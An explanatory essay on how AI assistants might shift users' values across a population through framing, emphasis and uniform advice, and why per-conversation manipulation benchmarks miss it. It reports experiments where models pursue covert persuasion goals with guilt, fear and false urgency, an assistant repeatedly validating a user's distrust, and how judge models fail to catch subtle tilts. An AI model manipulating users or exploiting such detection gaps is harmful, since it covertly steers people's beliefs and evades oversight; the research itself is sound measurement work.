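# Value influence that appears only across a population, and why tests of single conversations miss it

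## What is diffuse value influence?

Diffuse value influence is a change in what people value that is too small or spread out to identify in one conversation and appears only across many conversations or people. It matters for AI assistants because one model answers a very large number of people, so any consistent pattern in its answers reaches all of them.

Suppose that many people ask an assistant whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner does not want to live there. The assistant answers accurately, in a balanced tone, and leaves the decision to the asker. But every answer gives career slightly more room than the relationship, with perhaps four sentences on salary, seniority and prospects and three on the partner. A reader of any one answer would find nothing wrong with it, and the extra sentence may well suit that asker's circumstances. But if nearly every answer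 has the same imbalance, and if readers take part of their sense of what matters from what they read, the askers as a group could come to weigh career more heavily than they otherwise would have. This example follows one in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which warns that "apparent balance can conceal unequal emphasis".

### Values, value priorities and attitudes

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person finds desirable and that guides them across many situations. Honesty is a value because it affects how people act at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, adds that values are tied to emotion, so people who prize independence become agitated when something threatens it. People also use values as standards for judging actions, policies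 and one another.

Few people reject either professional success or a loving relationship, but people differ in how important each is to them relative to the other. This ordering makes up their value priorities. Priorities affect what people do because almost any action serves some values at the expense of others. In Schwartz's example, a person who goes to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but give up some pleasure, independence and excitement. People do not notice this weighing in most daily decisions. Schwartz (2022) observes that they become aware of their values when a decision has conflicting implications for things they cherish, as when someone has a job offer in one city and a partner in another.

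An attitude is narrower because it concerns one particular object or policy. Albarracin (2021) takes the usual definition from the psychologists Eagly and Chaiken, in which a person evaluates "a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor". If the assistant's answer makes the asker keener on this job, it has changed an attitude. If the asker afterwards also gives advancement more weight against close relationships in other decisions, such as whether to work at weekends, their value priorities have changed.

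Researchers cannot infer values directly from attitudes. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal is probably tolerant and intellectually open, but Schwartz points out that an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could make the same choice. Answers to attitude questions also depend on circumstances. Schwartz cites Clarke and colleagues, who examined a well-known four-item survey that sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists". When they replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each category changed substantially. The version with the jobs item classified more people as materialists when unemployment was high, and the version with the prices item did so when inflation was high. A change in opinions about a particular job or law is therefore not enough to show that values have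 changed.

Rahman and colleagues separate a person's underlying value hierarchy, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment, which respond to context. Influence on either could matter. A shift in priorities that lasts only an afternoon can still decide where someone lives if they accept the offer that afternoon.

### Schwartz's circle and its questionnaire

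To say that a population has moved toward career and away from relationships, researchers need a classification of values and a way to place people within it. Schwartz's is the most widely used. He began with ten basic values, derived from three requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of values into nineteen.

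The values form a circle in which each blends into the next. A single action can serve neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, because they are compatible, but it can rarely serve values on opposite sides, such as excitement and security, which conflict. Where researchers divide the circle is partly a matter of convenience. Many studies use four large groups, called higher-order values.

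| Higher-order value | What it emphasizes | Narrower values in the group | In the job decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Enhancement | One's own interests, success and control | Achievement; power over people; power over resources | The salary and the senior title |
| Openness to Change | New ideas, actions and experiences | Independence of thought; independence of action; stimulation | A new city and a fresh challenge |
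| Self-Transcendence | The welfare of others | Caring; dependability; concern for all people; tolerance; protection of nature | The partner's happiness |
| Conservation | Order, self-restriction and the status quo | Personal security; societal security; tradition; obedience to rules; avoidance of upsetting others | A settled home and a familiar routine |

Three of the nineteen values are on the border between two groups. Hedonism is between Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement, "face" (protecting one's public image) is between Self-Enhancement and Conservation, and humility is between Conservation and Self-Transcendence.

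The values in the circle also divide by focus. Self-Enhancement and Openness to Change have a personal focus because they concern outcomes for oneself, while Self-Transcendence and Conservation mostly have a social focus because they concern relations with others and with institutions. One exception is personal security, a Conservation value that Schwartz and colleagues place on the personal side. The job decision roughly follows this division, so an answer that dwells on career favours the personal side.

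The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-RR, is based on the nineteen-value theory. It has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person in one sentence by what that person finds important, and respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The word "values" never appears. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain that this indirect method suits people who have never put their values into words, and that asking respondents to compare the person to themselves, rather than themselves to the person, keeps their attention on the goal in the sentence. When they tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, it measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups.

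Raw ratings must be corrected for how each person uses the scale before they show priorities. A person who answers 5 to everything and a person who answers 3 to everything have the same priorities, because neither rates any value above another. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating across all items from that person's score on each value. The corrected scores measure relative importance and sum to roughly zero, so a rise in one lowers the others. As a result, an asker who comes to care more about career, and exactly as much as before about the partner, will show a lower corrected score for caring.

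Rahman and colleagues reduce the four corrected scores to a single number, personal focus minus social focus:

(4 × Openness to Change + 3 × Self-Enhancement) / 7 − (5 × Conservation + 5 × Self-Transcendence) / 10

The weights match the number of items behind each score in the shortened 19-item forms. Zero means equal weight on the two sides, and a positive number means a lean toward the personal side. The person's average rating is subtracted equally from both sides, so it cancels out of the difference.

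### Persuasion, manipulation and nudging

An assistant might move someone along this scale in several ways, and most research concerns the more conspicuous ones. Rational persuasion supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to reflect on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. In the job example, an assistant would manipulate the person asking if it said that a partner who really cared would never stand in the way, or if it invented a deadline for the offer. An identifiable move of this kind is called a manipulative tactic. Nudging changes how a choice is presented while leaving every option open and economic incentives much as they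 were, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. Philosophers have explained manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. None of these accounts covers every case comfortably, and they differ on whether an unnoticed tilt toward career counts. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The job answers come close to that description, since no asker can see that everyone else received the same tilt. Many rival accounts require an intention to lead the person astray, which would exclude the tilt. The dispute has limited bearing on measurement, because on either view the conversation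 contains no guilt trip, threat or falsehood that a reader could point to.

### How accurate answers could move a population

Diffuse influence could work through framing, through selective emphasis, or through nudges toward the same answer.

Framing is the choice among equivalent descriptions of the same facts. *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) defines a framing effect as one in which equivalent descriptions of a choice lead people to choose differently. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients agree to an operation more often when told of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate. The assistant can describe the job as offering a raise that the asker would gain by moving or forgo by staying. The sum is the same, but the second wording presents staying with the partner as a loss.

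Selective emphasis gives some true considerations more space, an earlier place or more weight than others. Examples include the answer with four sentences on career and three on the relationship, and an answer that gives both equal space but always begins with the salary. Unlike framing, selective emphasis can change which facts the reader has at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar effect in nutrition labels. The information on them is accurate, but it may lead shoppers to choose food for health rather than taste because it bears only on health.

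An assistant can nudge many people toward the same answer by offering them all the same resolution. Suppose it nearly always suggests that the asker take the job for a six-month trial and visit at weekends. The suggestion is sensible, and anyone may ignore it. But couples who would have worked out a dozen different arrangements, some odd but well suited to them, now nearly all start from the same one.

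Across a population, these regularities could produce a mean shift, homogenization, or both. A mean shift is a change in the population's average position on a value or attitude. Homogenization is a reduction in the differences between people or texts, which can happen without changing the average. For example, four askers might have scores for personal minus social focus of −1.0, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which average zero. If selective emphasis raises every score by 0.1, the average becomes 0.1 but the two most distant people remain 2.0 points apart, so there is a mean shift without homogenization. If a shared answer instead moves each person halfway to the middle, the scores become −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The greatest distance halves but the average is still zero, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss the change.

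Framing, emphasis and shared answers can each both shift the average and narrow the differences between people. For example, giving everyone the same career-first answer might move relationship-minded askers a long way and career-minded askers hardly at all, which would raise the average priority placed on career and narrow the differences.

### Influence without intent

Diffuse value influence can occur without the model or its developer intending it. Any answer to the job question has to mention some considerations before others and choose words to describe each. Similarly, a physician who gives both the survival rate and the fatality rate has to give one of them first. Rahman and colleagues note that a language model acting as a neutral thinking partner still selects which considerations to raise, how to frame them and how much attention to give each. The model still makes these selections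 even if its developer forbids recommendations and it fully complies.

The literature on nudging allows for unintended influence. Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced the term, define a nudge as an "aspect" or "factor" of a choice rather than as someone's deliberate act, and they recognize that a framing effect can be accidental. Mongin and Cozic remark on the ambiguity in this definition. Whether unintended influence is harmful is a separate question. Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not make all of it acceptable, just as the jostling on a crowded train does not entitle a passenger to push someone out of the door.

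### The claim under examination

The claim is that tactic benchmarks, which score a model by how often manipulative tactics appear in its replies or conversations, cannot detect diffuse value influence, but that other study designs might, such as analyses of many outputs together and experiments that measure the values of many people. The first part rests on what these benchmarks count, and it would weaken if their scores turned out to track changes in people's values anyway. The second part depends on whether the influence, if it exists, is large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation among people in samples that researchers can afford.

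Both parts affect what developers can claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. If the first part holds, a low score for manipulative tactics cannot by itself support the claim that an assistant does not influence its users' values.

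## What do manipulation benchmarks measure, and do their scores track changes in people?

A tactic benchmark starts with a list of manipulative tactics and their definitions. Its designers then create conversations in which the tactics could appear, by sending prepared prompts to the model being tested or by having another model play the user. A separate model, the judge, reads each conversation and labels any tactic on the list. The score is the share of replies or conversations that receive a label.

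None of these steps involves a person whose mind could change. The score measures the model's behaviour, and it would indicate influence on people only if more tactics usually went with more change in people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether this is so, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) did too. Both studies recorded conversations between models and people, and what the people believed before and after.

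### How a tactic benchmark produces its score

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for six categories of dark patterns, which are design features that steer software users against their own intentions. Brand bias means favouring the products of the model's own developer. User retention means fostering a sense of friendship that misrepresents what a chatbot is, and anthropomorphization means presenting the model as a person. Sycophancy means dishonestly reinforcing the user's existing views, and harmful generation means producing dangerous or misleading content. Sneaking means changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarize or reword it.

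The team wrote sample prompts to draw out each pattern and used language models to produce more, for a total of 660. In one, the user has had a rough day, has nobody to talk to and wants a friend to chat with. In another, the user asks the model to correct the grammar of a sentence that calls traditional news outlets obsolete and irrelevant. The team sent every prompt once to each of 14 models, and three judge models read all 9,240 replies. For the lonely user, the judges decided whether the reply tried to foster a friendship. For the sentence about news outlets, they decided whether the correction changed the meaning.

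On average, the judges found the pattern in 48% of conversations, ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are out of date, but later benchmarks use much the same procedure. Even for those models, 48% does not estimate how often users encounter manipulation, because the prompts were deliberately provocative. Kran and colleagues describe the patterns as expected behaviour under such prompting. The average also includes harmful generation, such as writing a persuasive essay in favour of starvation diets at a user's request. The essay may endanger its readers, but writing it does not manipulate the user who requested it.

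The score also depends on the judge. The team compared the judges' labels with labels that three people gave to 1,680 conversations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across judges, kappa ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful generation, but only from 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking and from 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy.

Sneaking is the category closest to selective emphasis, because a summary can change a text's meaning through what it stresses. The judges agreed with people only moderately on sneaking, even though they could compare the response with the user's original sentence. When someone asks about a job offer, there is no original text, so a judge has no standard for calling the fourth sentence on career excessive.

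Other benchmarks replace the single prompt with a simulated conversation. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) introduced PersuSafety, which generates ethical and unethical persuasion tasks, then has one model try to persuade another over several turns. It records how often the persuading model refuses an unethical task and how often it uses unethical strategies when it goes ahead. Models used more of these strategies when the task gave the persuader something to gain or put it under pressure to succeed. A test without such incentives or pressure could therefore produce a lower rate of unethical strategies for the same model.

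*CogManip* (2026) extended this approach to 13,000 four-turn dialogues, in which 13 models each spoke to the same simulated user. It rates how strongly each of 15 strategies appears, from 0 to 10. It also includes a "Manipulation Resistance Index" for how well the user keeps an independent judgment. Because the user is a language model, the index describes how one model responds to another rather than influence on people.

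MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the broadest recent benchmark that covers manipulation. Its 809 measures of helpful and harmful behaviour extend far beyond manipulation and include whether a model makes value judgments on the user's behalf. The team tested ten models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6, in 48,540 simulated conversations. In one, a model gave the user a balanced framework for deciding on a job offer, then told them to turn it down when they pressed for a definite answer. A judge that read only the first reply would have missed this change.

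A benchmark can detect more in longer conversations, but the judge still reads them one at a time. MIT Media Lab cautions that its scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure effects on users. A model may pass a test of supporting the user's agency without making any user more autonomous.

### Propensity and efficacy in Google DeepMind's experiments

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it. If an assistant tried to make everyone who asked about the job offer feel guilty, but they all ignored it, it would have high propensity and no efficacy. An assistant that always spent an extra sentence on career would have some efficacy if readers gave career more weight as a result, even though its measured propensity would be zero. Tactic benchmarks measure propensity,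 so they could indicate influence only to the extent that propensity and efficacy rise and fall together.

Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants rated a belief or preference from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again. In the policy experiments, they considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two invented supplements with different side effects.

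The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. One group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was explicitly told to pursue it with manipulative tactics. The second group talked to a model that also had a covert goal but was not told to use such tactics, and was told not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The control group had no model and turned over cards with written arguments, which also favoured one side.

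Afterwards, participants could act on their views. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the others they could ask to see an adviser, put bonus money into their investment strategy, or spend some of it on a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

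A judge model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group;
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user;
- casting doubt on the user's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use tactics and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. The researchers did not count tactics in the finance and health conversations because they had validated the judge only on policy. The outcome percentages below are calculated from the participant counts in the paper.

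| Public policy experiments | Covert goal and instructions to use tactics | Covert goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | No model |
| Strengthened their belief (of those who began neutral or on the favoured side) | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Changed sides (of those who began on the other side) | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
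| Gave up bonus money as a donation | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Tactics were more than three times as common in the first column as in the second, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two. Both models changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. Neither model had a statistically significant difference from the cards on donations.

A non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equal. For strengthened beliefs, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of the covert goal alone to about 6 points in favour of the added tactics. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the instructions to manipulate, but not a modest one.

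The finance and health results also complicate the finding. In finance, 49% of participants strengthened their belief when the model was told to use tactics, compared with 42% when it was given only the goal. In health, 55% changed sides when the model was told to use tactics, compared with 41% when it was not. Both differences were significant and may reflect the tactics, but nobody can tell without tactic counts for those conversations. The instructions also differed on deception, which only the model without tactics was told to avoid.

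Comparisons between individual policy conversations were mixed too. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. The correlations may also reflect when the model used each tactic. If it appealed to guilt mainly when participants were already resisting, guilt would appear to backfire even if it had no effect.

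Labelling errors would weaken any correlation that exists. The judge was right in 94.8% of clear cases but only 57.3% of a harder set that the researchers had filled with borderline replies. This makes the total number of tactics a poor guide to how far a model will move its users, though a particular tactic may still work on a particular person.

Efficacy is also an imperfect measure because it includes change through sound argument as well as through manipulation, which is why the paper calls it persuasive efficacy. It also depends on what the model is compared with. The cards presented one side more favourably, an extreme form of selective emphasis, and 31% of their readers who began on the other side of a policy question changed sides. No group read balanced cards or nothing at all, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway. In health, where the cards were reviews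 from a focus group, the model given only a covert goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed significant differences in how often people changed their beliefs or acted. A propensity score contains no information about the audience, so the same score could correspond to different effects in different populations.

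The researchers also ran policy conversations with simulated users, and tactic rates roughly doubled, to 64.5% with instructions to use tactics and 22.3% with only a covert goal. They think this is probably because simulated users behave differently from real ones. When the model's only instruction was to help the simulated user reach a decision, the rate fell to 1.9%. This condition is the closest to ordinary use, but it had no human participants, so there were no beliefs to compare.

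The study's outcome measures detect large changes in individuals better than small changes across many people. To count as having strengthened a belief, a participant had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. To count as having changed sides, a participant had to cross 50. If every participant had moved two points in the same direction, the group average would have shifted, but few participants would have counted except those who began near the middle. Each scale also recorded attitudes to only one policy, fund or supplement, and the study did not measure how participants prioritized their values.

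Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit, writing that a study of conversations between one model and one person "only partially addresses" the manipulation of groups or societies. They also note that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm across a society, and treat low-stakes changes in an experiment as a possible sign of that risk.

### Detector scores and belief change in the PUPPET study

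Shen and colleagues asked more directly whether the labels detectors give a conversation predict how much the user's belief moves. Their dataset, PUPPET, comes from 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who discussed everyday questions with GPT-4o. One question was whether to spend more time on a career and earn more money, or to focus on improving one's quality of life. Participants who chose this question rated the statement "Overworking can improve life outcomes" from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges with the model.

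The study had six conditions. In four, the model had a hidden aim that was either beneficial or harmful, such as increasing the user's dependence on AI. In half of these, the model had information about the participant's background and personality, and in the other half it kept its replies generic. At each turn it could use one of three randomly drawn tactics or none. The list of tactics included describing a choice as a gain or a loss, so a benchmark can cover framing that is plain in a single reply. In the remaining two conditions, the model was a neutral assistant instructed to give balanced pros and cons.

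Ratings rose or fell by about 16 points on average. The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. They describe these as four frameworks, but the frameworks named in their text and in their results table only partly match. The table reports nine scores, and eight of them had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. One of the eight, a PersuSafety label for whether a conversation contained any unethical strategy, had a correlation of −0.023.

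The exception, also from PersuSafety, was an overall rating of the conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Its correlation of 0.137 was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in how participants ranked by size of change. Because the rating is a general impression of how convincing the model was, it is closer to a prediction of efficacy than to a count of tactics.

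The near-zero correlations may not reflect how well the original detectors work, because Shen and colleagues adapted the detectors' prompts and ran them all on GPT-4o. They also used some detectors on material far from what they were designed for. MentalManip was developed with film dialogue and CLAIM was made for courtroom transcripts, so each might do better on that material than on advice about careers or loneliness.

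Noise in the ratings matters as well. A person who moves a slider from 55 to 62 may have changed their mind slightly or may only have placed the slider less carefully the second time. In the standard approximation, noise reduces a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the detector × reliability of the change score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. If it were 0.5 for both measures, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.10, and one of 0.50 as 0.25. With 1,035 conversations, chance would move an observed correlation by only about 0.06 in either direction. Noise could therefore hide a weak relationship between tactics and belief change, but it could hide a strong one only if the measures were almost entirely noise.

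The test also measures the size of the change but ignores its direction. If one participant moves 20 points toward the model's hidden aim and another moves 20 points away from it, they get the same score, although only the first was persuaded. A detector of successful manipulation should rate them differently, but it would do worse on this test if it did. Still, the persuasiveness rating did no better when direction was included. Its correlation with the signed change was lower, at 0.095.

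The hidden harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved toward the harmful belief. A complete absence of influence therefore cannot explain the detectors' poor performance.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating. Without personal information about the participant, the models' predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. These correlations are much higher than the detectors', but the two tasks were different. The predicting models received the participant's starting rating and had to predict the direction of the change as well as its size. The detectors received no starting rating, and the researchers compared their scores mainly with the size of the change.

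Knowing the starting rating is a considerable advantage in predicting change. A person who begins at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. People with extreme first ratings also tend to give less extreme second ones, because part of the first rating was chance. A formula that predicted every rating would move somewhat toward the middle could therefore correlate positively with the actual changes without using the conversation. Shen and colleagues do not report how well the starting rating predicts change by itself, so the contribution of the conversation is unknown. A fairer test would give both methods the starting rating, have them predict the same signed change, and report how much each improves on the starting rating alone.

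The result is still evidence against treating these detectors' scores as estimates of influence. It does not show that every tactic score would fail, and it is based only on ratings taken immediately after one conversation.

Neither study shows how ordinary use affects people. Both of Google DeepMind's model conditions and four of PUPPET's six conditions had a covert goal. PUPPET's other two conditions used neutral assistants, which are closer to ordinary use, but the detector correlations pool all six conditions. An ordinary assistant has no instruction to make people favour overwork, so any influence it has would come from habits of wording and emphasis that no one requested. Evidence that tactic counts are a poor guide to deliberate influence makes it risky to assume that they are a good guide to unintended influence, but it is not a direct test of unintended influence.

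### The case for measuring tactics

Tactic benchmarks can be justified even if their scores don't predict belief change. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs when the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for the person. If an assistant tells someone that a caring partner would never stand in the way of their career, it treats that person badly even if they see through the remark and decline the job. On this view, manipulation is wrong even when it fails, so attempts are worth counting in themselves.

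A person who cares only about consequences could reply that an unsuccessful guilt trip does little damage. The European Union's AI Act similarly prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. The rate at which a model uses manipulative tactics cannot show whether the model's conduct meets that condition. Developers can still use the rate to identify conduct they would not want repeated across a very large number of conversations, whether or not the law forbids it.

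The practical argument for manipulation benchmarks is that a developer can test a model's behaviour before release, whereas its effects on the public appear only afterwards. Experiments with volunteers can show some of these effects earlier, but researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm to measure it. With simulated users, developers can run harsher tests. They can also repeat the same test on each new version of a model to see whether guilt trips or false urgency have become more common, provided the model does not recognize the test and change its behaviour.

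Shen and colleagues say that finding deceptive language or unethical strategies, as the detectors they examined do, is valuable in its own right, and that predicting how far a belief will move is a different task. On that reading, the near-zero correlations are a reason to add measurements of people while continuing to count tactics.

The justification does not extend to influence without tactics. An accurate answer with four sentences on career and three on the partner contains no attempt to get around anyone's reasoning, so it should pass a benchmark of process harm. A high tactic rate can be enough reason for a developer to withhold a model, but a low rate does not show that the model has little effect on users' beliefs. In the policy experiments, the model that used far fewer tactics changed people's minds about as often as the model that used many.

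## Why can a scorer that reads one conversation at a time miss a real effect?

Because the judge in a tactic benchmark reads each conversation separately, it could miss influence in three situations even if it made no mistakes. The assistant's answers may lean one way too slightly to detect in a single transcript. Each answer may be sound, but the assistant may give everyone the same one. Or the effect may arise in people, through repetition or their contact with one another, and not appear in any transcript.

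### A tilt too slight to see in one transcript

Suppose a neutral assistant discusses career before the relationship in 50% of its answers about job offers, and a tilted assistant does so in 52%. A judge sees one transcript, equally likely to come from either assistant, and has to guess which one wrote it. The best rule is to guess "tilted" if career comes first and "neutral" if it doesn't. This is right for 52% of the tilted assistant's answers and 50% of the neutral one's, or 51% overall, which is barely better than chance. No judge could do better, because the order of the topics is the only clue and both assistants produce both orders. Real answers contain more clues, but even if one reply contained 20 independent choices of this kind, each with the same two-point tilt, the best guess would be right only about 54% of the time.

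With many transcripts the tilt becomes visible. The number needed to distinguish a rate p₁ from a reference rate p₀ is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the tilt if it exists (80% power). To distinguish 52% from 50%, n must be about 4,900.

| Share of answers with career first (reference: 50%) | Best guess from one transcript | Transcripts needed |
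|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% right | 19,600 |
| 52% | 51% right | 4,900 |
| 55% | 52.5% right | 780 |
| 60% | 55% right | 190 |

Detecting a tilt half as large takes roughly four times as many transcripts. These figures assume that researchers already know the reference rate. If they have to estimate it from a second assistant, they need about 9,800 transcripts from each assistant. The transcripts must also be independent, because 4,900 replies to a single question would reveal a tilt on that question but provide little evidence about any other.

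Inconsistent judging further raises the number of transcripts needed. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the paper behind MIT Media Lab's benchmark, reports that when the judge assessed the same 240 pairs of a conversation and a behaviour three times, two runs agreed 88.3% of the time on average. If all the disagreement came from random errors, equally likely in either direction, about 6% of judgments would be wrong. A two-point tilt would then appear as about 1.75 points, and researchers would need about 6,400 transcripts to detect it. Extra transcripts can compensate for random errors, but not for a judge that consistently errs in the same direction.

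Language models do produce tilts of this general kind. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to write or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the author's side, because an author would probably reject the others. Even so, one model, Gemma 3 12B, moved a set of Twitter posts in a consistent direction on each topic, toward "against" on atheism and toward "in favour" on all the others. An author comparing one draft with one edit might notice only livelier wording. The researchers found the direction by comparing up to 400 pairs on a topic. They measured shifts in the attitudes the texts expressed and did not test whether readers'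 values changed.

### Sound answers that are all the same

An answer can also contribute to a problem even if it is easy to notice, carefully reasoned and right for the person who asked. If the assistant suggests the six-month trial to nearly everyone with a job offer, a judge who sees only one of these answers could examine it at length, rightly approve it, and still miss the pattern.

To see what repeated pulls toward a common answer could do, place people on a scale from 0 (the relationship matters far more) to 100 (career matters far more). Their positions have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 20. Suppose each conversation moves a person 2% of the way to the mean:

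new position = old position + 0.02 × (50 − old position)

Someone at 90 moves to 89.2 and someone at 10 moves to 10.8, changes that neither they nor a judge would notice. The average stays at 50 because the movements balance. But each conversation shrinks every person's distance from 50 by 2%, so the standard deviation after k conversations is 20 × 0.98ᵏ. After 50 conversations, it is about 7.3, and the person who began at 90 is at about 65.

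This happens only if nothing fades between conversations, which is a strong assumption. If each person moves a tenth of the way back to their original position before the next conversation, the standard deviation stops falling at about 17. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the same contrast in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of opinion in which people keep giving some weight to their original views, and the population typically keeps disagreeing instead of reaching consensus.

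Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated 500 people who consulted an AI that reported the average of everyone's opinions. Even when people gave the AI's answer a weight of only 1%, they all converged on one opinion, since nothing tied them to their original opinions. When they listened to the AI only if its answer was close to their own view, separate clusters of opinion often survived. The eventual loss of variety therefore depends heavily on whether people ignore advice far from their own views, and much less on how far any one conversation moves them.

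Giving everyone the same advice can harm the group even when it is the best advice for each person. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers and other decision-makers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, say this loss is modest and arises only under particular conditions. They worry more that a group may stop learning.

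In their simulations, 1,000 people chose one after another between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever had done better so far. They were more likely to miss the better option when everyone saw the same record of results than when they were split into groups with separate records. An unlucky start could put everyone off the better option if they shared a record, but with separate records some group was likely to keep trying it. Similarly, if all the couples take the six-month trial, they produce no evidence about the odder arrangements they might have tried without the assistant.

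### Effects that arise in people

Some influence may depend on what happens across conversations. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. But over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and the person may find alternatives harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a claim about every system. They use it to argue that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample of outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. They call the underestimation of such harms "trajectory neglect".

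Reading the person's whole history with the assistant would help only partly. It might show that their questions became more suspicious, and each question may partly reflect the previous reply. But it would not show how the person interpreted the replies or who else was advising them. If the person became more isolated over the same months, the assistant may have contributed, isolation may have led them to use the assistant more, or both. Repeated use can also help someone, for instance in managing a difficult task, so a long history is not itself a sign of harm.

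Influence may also reach people who never used the assistant, through those who did. This is spillover, and Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled it by placing an AI between the members of a social network. At each step, a person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions that the people they follow appear to express. The AI edits those expressed opinions and pulls them slightly toward a position of its own. In a simplified network, where everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the eventual shift in average opinion is the average bias from a single round of edits multiplied by:

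(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight that people give their original opinion, and m is the share of an expressed opinion that survives editing. If λ is 0.1 and m is 0.9, the population moves about 4.7 times as far as the edits alone would move it. If λ is 0.6 and m is still 0.9, it moves only about 0.6 times as far, so the network dampens the bias. In this version of the model, the network can amplify the bias only when people give their original opinions less than half the weight.

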